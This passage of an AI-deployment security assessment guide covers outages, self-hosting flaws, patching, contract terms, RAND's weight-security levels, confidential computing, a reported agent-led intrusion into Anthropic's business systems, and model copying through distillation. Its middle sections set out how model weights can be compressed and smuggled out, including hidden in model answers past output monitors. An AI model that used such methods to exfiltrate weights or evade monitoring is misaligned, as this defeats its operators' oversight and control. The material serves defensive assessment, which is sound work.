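A government can also cut off the service itself. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The suspension lasted 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Customers who used the models through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft were not protected, and were due to regain access after customers on Anthropic's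 own platforms. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an application that could switch to an older one could continue.

### When the provider is down

Ordinary outages are more common than government orders. Ookla, which collects users' reports of faults, counted 51 "major disruption days" across the leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). A day counted if reports exceeded ten times a service's normal volume, so the figures don't show how long services were down.

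A second provider is a sensible fallback, though it may fail at the same time as the first. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages that began within about an hour and a half of each other. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that a SpaceX data centre in Memphis had failed, affecting xAI's Grok and other companies that use the centre. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. Some people speculated that users switching from the other two services then overloaded OpenAI's. If a supplier has a backup provider, an assessor should ask whose data centres the main and backup providers use.

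The fallback model needs its own security tests, since it may be easier to hijack than the usual one. The assessor should also watch the supplier switch to it. If the system uses a model to screen incoming messages for attacks, the software should hold messages when that model doesn't respond, rather than let them through unchecked.

### The case for and against self-hosting

An operator that handles client secrets gains real advantages by running the model's weights itself. It does not send prompts to a model provider, so a provider's new retention rule cannot affect it. It also chooses when the model changes, and a provider's outage does not stop the system. The operator can disconnect the machine from the internet, as the charity did with its press-release summariser.

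In return, the operator takes over the provider's security work. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes a security team on call at all hours. A small law firm may have one IT manager, who is sometimes away. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that large platforms can patch and enforce rules centrally, while the many smaller hosts have inconsistent practices.

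Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, shows how self-hosting can go wrong. It has no built-in login. A standard installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but the official instructions for running it in a container, and many tutorials, open it to the network and, without a firewall, possibly to the whole internet. Internet-wide scanners list open servers within hours, and anyone who finds one can use or delete its model. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which AI serving software is designed for a trusted network that the operator must provide.

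Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, checked Ollama's usual port on every public IPv4 address each day for a year. Over the year, they found open Ollama servers at 152,137 addresses. The daily number rose from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,059 a year later. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and a tenth appeared on at least 90 days.

Few of the open servers received updates. For each of five known flaws, the researchers identified the addresses running an outdated version at the start and rechecked them on the last day. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The share of outdated servers fell for most of the flaws, mainly because new servers came online with newer software. The version the researchers saw most often over the year dated from 2024 and had a known flaw that could let attackers run code.

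The total overstates the number of machines, because a machine that changes its address is counted again. An old version number does not prove that an attack would work. Some of the servers may also have been decoys, since Hammouchi and Lenzini built one that imitates Ollama to attract attackers.

Other counts are much higher. Hou and colleagues found 155,423 public Ollama services on 20 April 2025, among 320,102 services of 15 kinds. Five days later, Xu and colleagues found 16,821, their highest count for any single day. Hou and colleagues' count is probably higher because they relied on a search engine's index, which may include servers that have since gone offline. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days and found that 48% advertised the ability to call tools. That is worrying, although a model can support tools without anyone having connected one.

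These surveys show that many people make the same basic mistake and do not fix it, but they cannot show how often self-hosting fails, because a careful operator's server would not appear in them. Self-hosting is safer for an operator that has staff to patch and monitor the system and whose main concern is disclosure to a provider. An operator without such staff is usually better off with a managed service that has suitable data-retention terms. An offline machine like the charity's is an exception, since strangers cannot reach it.

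An assessor can easily check whether outsiders can use the model without logging in, by scanning the operator's public addresses from outside and trying to reach it. Xu and colleagues advise operators to block public access to Ollama's port, keep the program on a local or private connection, and put remote access behind an encrypted gateway that requires a login.

### A flaw in an inference server

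A login is not always enough. vLLM is a widely used inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests. In February 2026, its developers disclosed a flaw with the identifier CVE-2026-22778 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) reproduces their advisory. The attack worked like this:

1. An attacker sent the server a request with a link to a specially made video.
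2. vLLM downloaded the video and passed it to a decoding library.
3. The library wrote more data than its allotted memory could hold, overwriting whatever was next to it.
4. The attacker used the overwritten memory to run commands on the server. An error message that revealed a memory address made this much easier.

A default installation of vLLM had no login. Setting an API key did not fully protect it, because one route processed the request before checking the key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* gave the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and listed no workaround that met the company's standards. Upgrading to version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

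Only servers running a model that accepts video were vulnerable, so an operator that needed only text could have avoided the vulnerability by choosing a text-only model. Placing the server on a private network would have helped, but not if the application forwarded links from strangers. For example, an assistant that passed every video link in an email to the model would have let the attack through the firewall.

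In June, NIST's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) recorded another vLLM flaw that could let an attacker run code on the server, this time through a malicious model published on Hugging Face. Fixing it required a further upgrade, to version 0.22.0.

### Isolation between customers

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine, and may put each program in a container to keep it apart from the rest of the machine. The containers still share the core of the machine's operating system, so the separation is weaker than it looks.

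*NVIDIAScape*, by the security company Wiz, describes a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the specialised chips that run AI models. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host machine with full administrator rights, and that program accepted some settings from the container. A malicious container could therefore make the helper load the attacker's code, giving the attacker control of the machine and of every other customer's data and models on it. Wiz demonstrated the attack with a three-line configuration file.

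Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published a security bulletin on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw, and operators that could not upgrade immediately could turn off the faulty step. The Hacker News (2025) repeated an estimate by Wiz, which sells cloud security, that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. The estimate doesn't show how many of those environments put unrelated customers on the same machine. On 18 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*.

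Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier than a container, such as a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container is still inside their own virtual machine. The assessor should ask the supplier what separates customers who share the same hardware. If the supplier answers "containers", the assessor should ask what other barriers there are.

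Data can also leak between customers who share a running model. To save time, an inference server may cache its intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuse them when the same text appears again. Hou and colleagues cite an attack called PROMPTPEEK, which reconstructs other users' prompts from patterns in how the server uses this cache. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents the sharing but makes the server somewhat slower.

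### Limiting the damage from a break-in

An operator should assume that an attacker will eventually get into one of its machines. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner organisations, recommends firewalls with allow lists, which block every connection except the approved ones. Dividing the network with these firewalls, called segmentation, keeps an intruder on the model server from reaching the billing database. The assessor can test this by trying to connect from the server to the database.

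Outbound connections should be restricted too. An inference server rarely needs to contact arbitrary websites, and the attack on vLLM depended on the server downloading a video from one. Three sources also sent Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy a program designed to collect cloud credentials, which would be much less useful on a server that can't contact unknown addresses. This restriction doesn't fully protect the law firm, because its assistant has to communicate with the mail system and an attacker might send data out that way.

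Development and production should be separate because programmers try out new packages and models, some of which may be malicious. A supplier may truthfully say it has two environments even though they share a database or a password. The assessor can test the separation by logging in with a developer's test account and trying to open the live system's logs. The assessor should also ask what data the programmers test with, because a copy of real client email needs the same protection as the original.

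Programs need passwords and keys to connect to one another. RAND recommends keeping these in a secret manager, which stores them in encrypted form and releases them only to approved programs. The assessor can ask the supplier to replace one key during the assessment. If nobody knows which programs will stop working when the key is replaced, the supplier would struggle to respond to the theft of a key.

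Backups should include the system prompt, settings and retrieval documents as well as the weights. NSA and its partners recommend immutable backups, which nobody can alter, especially for logs. These prevent an intruder from erasing evidence, but they make it harder to delete a client's data on request. If the company deletes prompts after 30 days but keeps backups for a year, the true retention period is about 13 months. An assessor should watch the company restore a backup, since an untested one may not work.

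Limits on resource use protect availability and the budget. The operator can cap the length of inputs and outputs, the number of requests per user, the number of steps an agent may take and the total monthly cost. Without caps, one customer can slow the system for everyone, and an intruder can use the operator's computers for free. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use open servers to write spam and phishing messages while the owners pay for the electricity. A spending alert can't replace a cap, because the money may be spent before anyone reads the alert.

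### Why patching time needs a number

In November, Deutscher (2026) noted in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that AI has accelerated the discovery of software flaws. By the middle of that month, the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. Many of these flaws existed before anyone found them, so the higher count does not mean that software has become worse. But if the total doubles and the exploited share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

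A supplier that patches at the same speed as last year is therefore more exposed. The average number of unpatched flaws is the rate at which fixes come out multiplied by the time the supplier takes to install them. Suppose the law firm's supplier needs fixes for two serious flaws each month and takes a month to install each one. On average, it has two serious unpatched flaws. If the rate rises to four a month, it has four, and it would have to install each fix in two weeks to get back to two.

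A supplier's promise to "patch promptly" cannot be checked because it sets no deadline. A buyer might ask for fixes to be installed within 48 hours when a flaw lets a stranger run code over the internet, and within 14 days for other serious flaws. These figures are starting points for negotiation, not an official standard. Both periods should start when the fix becomes public. If a flaw has no fix yet, the supplier should have a deadline for restricting access or turning off the affected feature.

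The supplier's record of installing updates is better evidence than its policy. If it uses vLLM with a video model, the assessor can ask when it installed version 0.14.1, which it needed from early February, and ask to see the deployment log. The longest delay matters as well as the average, which can hide one server that nobody updated for months. Some suppliers patch their operating systems every week but overlook the inference server, the container toolkit or the chip drivers. Others install the update but don't restart the program, so it keeps running the old code.

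Installing security updates quickly increases the risk that a faulty one will stop the service. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, not cyberattacks. The supplier should test each update briefly and be able to return to the previous version. Returning to that version also brings back the flaw the update was meant to fix, so the supplier must restrict access to the server until it has a working fix.

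### Contract terms to demand

Most of the answers in this section can change after the buyer signs. The contract should commit the supplier to the important ones, in terms specific enough that both sides would agree on whether the supplier had breached them.

| Subject | What the supplier should promise | Wording that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A maximum period for each model and feature, including logs and backups | "We offer zero data retention" |
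| Training | No training on prompts, outputs, files or feedback without written consent | "We do not train on your documents" |
| Location | Named countries for storage, processing and remote support, with notice before a new subcontractor receives data | "Your data reside in the UK" |
| New models | No move to a model with different data terms without written consent | "We may update our models to improve the service" |
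| Isolation | A named barrier between customers, stronger than a container | "We logically separate customer data" |
| Patching | Deadlines in hours or days for every part of the system, with records on request | "We apply patches promptly" |
| Incidents | Notice within a fixed number of hours, including for incidents at subcontractors | "We will notify you where the law requires" |
| Shutdown | A tested fallback, and the right to leave without penalty after a fixed number of days | "We are not liable for interruptions" |
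| Exit | Return and deletion of all data by a fixed date, including backups and any model trained on them | "We delete data in line with our policy" |

A contract cannot override a government order like the one in June, but it can settle who pays and how soon the customer may leave. The supplier also cannot be sure of keeping promises that go beyond what its own providers promise. If the law firm's software company promises to report incidents within 48 hours but its cloud company promises only to report them within a week, the firm may hear about a break-in too late. The assessor should compare the two contracts, or at least ask the software company to confirm in writing that its providers' terms support its own.

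A small firm can negotiate with a small software company, but a large provider will probably offer only its standard terms. The firm then has to choose among the available products and settings, and may decide to keep its most sensitive clients' email out of the system. The assessor should list each term that the supplier refused, because whoever approves the purchase accepts the resulting risks.

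## Hosting: protecting model weights and data in use

An intruder on the computer that runs a model can steal the model's weights, as well as the prompts and answers in the computer's memory. The assessor should first work out how much the weights matter, because protecting them can cost almost nothing or require a redesigned data centre.

### Are the weights worth stealing?

An unmodified open-weight model doesn't need protection from theft, because anyone can download it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. The operator still has to protect the integrity of the files by stopping intruders from replacing them.

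A fine-tuned model may be secret even if its base model is not. If the law firm's supplier trained the email assistant on fictional letters, someone who stole the weights would gain little except the supplier's work. But if the supplier used letters from real clients, a thief might be able to extract parts of them from the weights, so the weights need the same protection as the letters.

The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, are a prime target for theft because a thief can use the model without paying to train it and without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which such a model leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

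Weight theft matters even to a buyer that only rents access to a frontier model, because an attacker who can copy the weights from a running server can probably read customers' prompts there too. How well the provider protects its weights is therefore also evidence of how well it protects the buyer's data.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Attackers can:

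- run unauthorised code, for example through an unpatched flaw;
- steal or guess credentials;
- break the access control system itself;
- go around it, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights;
- use AI-specific methods, including copying a model through its outputs, which the next section covers;
- eavesdrop, or reach networks that are supposed to be isolated;
- enter the building or tamper with equipment;
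- compromise a supplier;
- bribe, threaten or plant an employee.

RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. Some are cheap; a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Guarding a server well does little to protect the weights if an engineer has left a second copy on a test machine.

The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, which consist mainly of governments. RAND then described five security levels (SLs), one for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

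| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access logs, login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; keys in a management system; an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; restricted software for using the weights; at most 20 people able to copy them |
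| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Physically separate storage; limits on outbound data built into hardware; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or specialised tamper-proof hardware; armed guards |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for an assessor worried about employees. At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights to other servers. At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly, and at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

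RAND does not offer the levels as a standard or a certification scheme. If a supplier says it "meets SL3", the assessor should ask who judged this and which systems they examined. A company might protect its public service well while its researchers work with a loosely guarded copy of the weights. The levels cover only theft of weights, so even SL4 would not show that a model resists prompt injection.

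Experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The higher levels are therefore less precise guides than the lower ones.

### Which levels have AI companies reached?

Public estimates put the leading AI companies well below SL5, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, was more critical of the companies' published plans, noting that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Both papers give outsiders' judgements rather than audit findings.

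Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures against misuse and weight theft that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own term and is different from RAND's SL3.

Commitments can also change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier safety commitments make sense only if competitors match them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections continue, and Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry. This recommendation does not show that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, cite competitive pressure as one reason voluntary commitments may not be enough.

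The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, who are preparing a technical roadmap for the highest security level. A first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has been published, but its publication does not show that anyone meets it.

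### How long it takes to copy a model

A large model takes time to copy, so a limit on outbound data can give the operator a chance to notice a theft. The basic calculation is:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × outbound rate)

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. At 1 gigabit per second, or 0.125 GB per second, a thief can copy it in about 19 minutes. A cap of 10 GB a day extends that to 14 days, but compression shortens it again:

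| Stolen copy | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | Under a 10 GB daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per weight | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 14 days |
| 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 16 times smaller than the original | 8.75 GB | 70 seconds | 21 hours |
| 160 times smaller than the original | 0.875 GB | 7 seconds | 2 hours |

The second row is a realistic minimum assumption, since 4-bit versions of models work reasonably well. The last two rows use figures from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Operators normally compress a model only to the point where it still runs quickly and well. A thief can compress it much further, then repair the damage with extra training after the theft.

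Brown and colleagues replaced each small group of weights with the closest match from a short list, then encoded the remaining errors in the same way. They retrained the rebuilt model on about 0.01% as much data as the original training used. This method compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, which they describe as 16-fold compression, although it is nearer 14-fold. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

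A 7-billion-parameter model lost much more, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though the researchers gave it far less repair training. The 160-fold figure is based only on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. The researchers did not test how well the rebuilt model worked, so the last row of the table shows an unproven attack that an operator should still plan for.

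### Setting a useful limit

RAND recommends assuming that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of their file size, which would be 14 GB for the 140 GB model. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting all outbound data to about 5% of that effective size per year, which is 700 MB, or 1.9 MB a day. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 KB, so this limit would allow only about 64 users.

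Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, their value seems to depend on the system. A strict cap could suit a research server that sends small results to a few people, but not a busy public service.

An attacker who controls the server of a public AI service can hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers (steganography) and collect them through fake accounts. Brown and colleagues modelled this for a system with 1.8 trillion weights and 200,000 fake accounts, with a tenth of the output carrying hidden data. By their formula, extracting the full weights through text alone would take 6,000 days, or 188 days after 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and less than 4 days.

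If the thief has a 0.1% chance of being detected each day, compression raises the chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25% to 83% for the text-only service. These results depend heavily on the assumed detection rate, and the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a busier thief is easier to catch.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence in which a separate, trusted server runs the same model on the same inputs with the same random settings, then checks whether the model would plausibly have produced each word fragment in the answer. A thief who changes the wording to hide data risks being detected. On a model with 30 billion weights, this reduced the amount of data that could leave unnoticed to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, with fewer than 1% false alarms. In the paper's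 example, secretly copying a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The method checks only the model's answers, so the operator still needs to block other routes by which the weights could leave.

Outbound limits protect fine-tuned models less well, because developers often save the result of fine-tuning in a small "adapter" file and combine it with the public base model when the system runs. If the email assistant's adapter is 200 MB, a thief limited to a steady 10 GB a day can take it in under half an hour, then legally download the base model. The supplier therefore has to rely on access controls and encryption to protect the adapter.

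An assessor can test a cap on outbound data by trying to send a large harmless file out of the server. The test should show when the transfer slows or stops, and whether anyone investigates. The assessor should also ask whether an administrator can turn off the cap and whether it covers all servers together. If each server has a separate cap, an attacker who controls 100 servers could stay under it by taking a hundredth of the weights from each.

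### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

**Encryption at rest** protects stored weights, logs and backups if someone steals a disk or copies a backup without the key. It does not stop an intruder who takes over the running system, because the software has already decrypted the data. RAND's SL2 calls for 256-bit encryption, with keys held in a key management system. The assessor should ask which people and programs can use those keys, since an administrator who can read both the files and the keys can decrypt the data.

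**Encryption in transit** protects data on the network. The assessor should find out where the encryption ends. If the law firm's encrypted connection ends at a gateway that forwards email to the model server unencrypted, anyone who controls the gateway or the internal network can read the email.

**Encryption in use** protects data in memory while the processor is using it. Ordinary inference keeps weights and prompts unencrypted in memory, where an administrator of the host machine may be able to copy them. Confidential computing addresses this risk by running inference in a trusted execution environment, whose memory the processor encrypts.

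RAND's experts strongly agreed that confidential computing is important, although RAND called the technology for AI chips immature in mid-2024. Two years later, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted still ranked implementing it fourth among priorities for AI security, and ranked developing a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Suppose that the law firm's supplier wants to run the assistant on a cloud company's machine without letting the cloud company read the weights or the partner's email. A typical arrangement works like this:

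1. **Measured start-up.** As the protected area starts, the hardware and trusted start-up software calculate hashes of the software they load. The processor records these "measurements" where later software cannot rewrite them.
2. **Memory protection.** The processor encrypts the protected area's memory with a key that it keeps inside the chip. The cloud company's software can start or stop the area but should not be able to read it.
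3. **Connecting the AI chip.** The software checks a separate signed report from the AI chip and opens an encrypted connection to it. If the supplier protects only the main processor, the weights may be exposed on the AI chip.
4. **A challenge.** The supplier's key service sends the protected area a new random number.
5. **Attestation.** The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the random number and a public key belonging to the protected area.
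6. **Verification.** The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with an approved list. It also checks the random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
7. **Key release.** If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this protected area can open it.
8. **Inference.** The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests. The law firm's software can check the attestation too before it sends any email.

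RAND's stricter condition for securing frontier weights is that the protected hardware should generate the decryption key and never release it. In the arrangement above, an attacker who breaks into the key service can get the key without attacking the protected machine.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that the software is safe. If the approved inference server has a flaw like the one in vLLM, an attacker may still be able to run code inside the protected area. RAND therefore also requires audited code that can output nothing except the model's answers. The assessor should verify these points:

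| What to verify | Test or evidence |
|---|---|
| The key service rejects unapproved software | Change one byte of the inference software and request the key |
| It rejects old reports | Send a valid report from the day before |
| It rejects insecure settings | Turn on debugging, or use firmware with a known flaw |
| The approved measurement matches reviewed code | Rebuild the software and compare hashes |
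| One person cannot approve new measurements | Try to add one without a second approval |
| The protection covers the AI chip and the prompts | Follow one request from the user's computer to the model and back |
| Nobody can copy data out by another route | Look for remote logins, crash reports and logs with readable text |

A screenshot of a successful attestation does not, on its own, show that the supplier's key service would reject a bad one. The assessor should also ask whom the arrangement protects against. Confidential computing could hide the partner's email from the cloud company but not from the law firm's own supplier, which writes the approved software and could program it to log every message.

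### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Identical data at the same memory address produce identical encrypted data, so an attacker can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secret keys.

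The researchers extracted keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report from a protected area that does not exist. The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, so that an AI program could appear protected when it was not. Other researchers had recently shown similar attacks, called Battering RAM and WireTap, on the older DDR4 memory.

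The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to a server and administrator-level control of its software. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD did not plan a fix. Nvidia said physical security controls could reduce the risk. RAND had warned in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips lacked protection against physical attacks.

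Confidential computing is still useful against other customers and ordinary cloud staff who manage machines remotely. It is much weaker against the cloud company itself, which has both kinds of access the attack needs, and against a government that can compel the company to help. A buyer worried about either should not treat attestation as proof that its data are unreadable.

Even if the supplier guards its own machines, an attacker could buy a genuine server, extract its attestation key and use that key to request the supplier's decryption key. If the key service accepts any genuine chip, it may send the decryption key to the attacker. The assessor should therefore check that the service accepts only registered machines in known data centres.

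### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had broken into some of Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says that the startup's researchers tried for several days to get in and failed, and that its AI agents then took under 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' business software.

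According to Cathedral, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. The startup presented this as evidence that flaws in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. It said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and that it kept the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed repairs. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral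 reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security risk and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* adds that Anthropic informed federal officials.

Both companies had an interest in how the public saw the incident. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to federal agencies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Their accounts mostly agree about which systems Cathedral entered, but differ more about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral followed the rules.

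The incident is consistent with effective separation between Anthropic's office systems and its weights, but did not fully test it. Stolen transcripts could help a more patient attacker identify the people who can reach the weights, then impersonate or bribe them. An assessor should ask whether the same accounts or login service give access to both environments, and have testers try to reach the weights from an ordinary office account.

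Separating the weights also does little to protect the knowledge of how to build a model, which can be as valuable as the weights. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this knowledge is harder to contain than a set of files because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It recommends dividing the knowledge so that fewer people and systems hold all of it.

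The law firm could have a similar problem even if its supplier fully isolates the model server. When a draft goes wrong, the partner might send the original email to the supplier's help desk, which keeps it in another company's customer-support software. The assessor should include such tools in the data-flow diagram, check which other applications can read their data, and find out how long they keep attachments.

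## Access: who can use, change and administer the system

The assessor needs a list of everyone who can get into the system and what each of them can do, because encryption and isolated servers don't protect against someone who signs in with a valid account. Users send inputs and receive outputs. Editors can change the weights, the system prompt, the retrieval store or the settings. Administrators control the machines and accounts, so they can usually give themselves user and editor access too.

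A supplier's answer often covers only the users. "Access requires a login and a second factor" may be true for the law firm's partners but not for the software company's staff who edit the system prompt. The assessor should ask the same six questions about each group. For the email assistant, good answers might be:

| | Using it | Changing it | Administering the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One named account per partner | A named account for each editor | Named accounts, separate from the ones for daily work |
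| Authentication | The firm's login, with a second factor | The same, plus a fresh login before a change | A physical security key |
| Permissions | The partner's own mailbox | One item each, so a prompt editor cannot replace the weights | Full rights for a few hours at a time |
| Approval | The firm's IT manager approves each account | A second person approves each change | A second person approves new administrators |
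| Logging | Each request and draft | The old and new versions, with both people's names | Every command, in a log that administrators cannot alter |
| Removal | On the day the person leaves | The same day, in every editing tool | Immediately, with new keys for everything the person could read |

Some of these go beyond the published criteria. RAND recommends a second authentication factor for all access to cloud data, and limits on who may start or modify training. ETSI only recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts.

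A second factor protects the sign-in. After that, the user's browser holds a session token, a temporary code that proves the user has signed in. A thief who copies the token needs neither the password nor the second factor. Google's researchers found a criminal group that ran a fake sign-up page for AI users and tricked visitors into pasting text that contained an active token, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Tokens that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them.

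Disabling a former employee's login may also leave other routes open, such as keys they created for a script or a password the whole team shares. The assessor can pick three people who left recently and search for them in every system on the inventory. Accounts that belong to nobody are also worth checking. In one break-in that Help Net Security describes, the intruder created an account that looked like an internal tool for reducing bills. Someone should be able to name the owner and purpose of every account.

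### Public, customer-only and staff-only systems

Anyone can use a public system, so its operator should expect attacks from people it cannot identify. With a customer-only system, the operator has a name, a contract and a payment record for each account, and can cut off an abuser. But a customer may be a competitor, and attackers can steal a customer's login. A staff-only system has the fewest users, but it is often connected to the most sensitive data, so one stolen login can do more harm.

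These labels describe only who can sign in. The law firm's assistant is restricted to staff, but anyone with an email account can add text to its input. The assessor should classify a system by its least trusted source of input as well as by its users.

### What each level of model access allows

People who can use a model have different levels of access to it. Each level in the table allows the attacks possible at the levels above it, as well as new ones.

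| Access | Attacks it opens |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Jailbreaks, extraction of memorised text, copying the model from its answers |
| Answers with probabilities | More precise membership inference; copying with fewer requests; a quicker search for inputs that change a decision |
| Fine-tuning | Removing safety training, or planting a backdoor in the fine-tuned version |
| Weights | Unlimited private experiments, without rate limits or logs |

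Suppose a job applicant can repeatedly submit a CV to a screening system. If the system returns only "reject", the applicant learns little from each attempt. If it returns "reject, 58%", and a new wording lowers that to 55%, the applicant knows to keep making similar changes. The 2025 version of *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, written by Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues for the security training organisation SANS, therefore recommends hiding confidence scores. This slows the applicant down but does not stop them, because they can still revise the CV until the decision changes.

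Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the interface and keep the result as a private version. Anyone with this access can change the model as well as use it. The assessor should ask who can start a fine-tuning job, and whether the operator tests the new version before people use it.

An attacker with a copy of the weights can try millions of inputs in private and send only the one that works. Abugharbia and colleagues point out that an attacker can also use a similar public model, since attacks often transfer between models. The law firm's assistant is built on an open-weight model, so a criminal could test a malicious email on the base model before sending it to the partner. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret makes this testing less reliable but does not prevent it.

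### Copying a model through its interface

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without ever touching its weights. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a legitimate method called distillation. An unauthorised copier uses the same method on someone else's model:

1. The copier collects questions on the tasks that its own model should learn.
2. It sends them to the target model, usually through many accounts.
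3. It saves the answers and discards the poor ones, sometimes by having the target model grade them.
4. It fine-tunes its own model on the remaining questions and answers.
5. It tests the result and collects more answers wherever the copy is weak.

The copy has different weights and may fail on subjects that the questions did not cover. It also probably lacks the original's safeguards.

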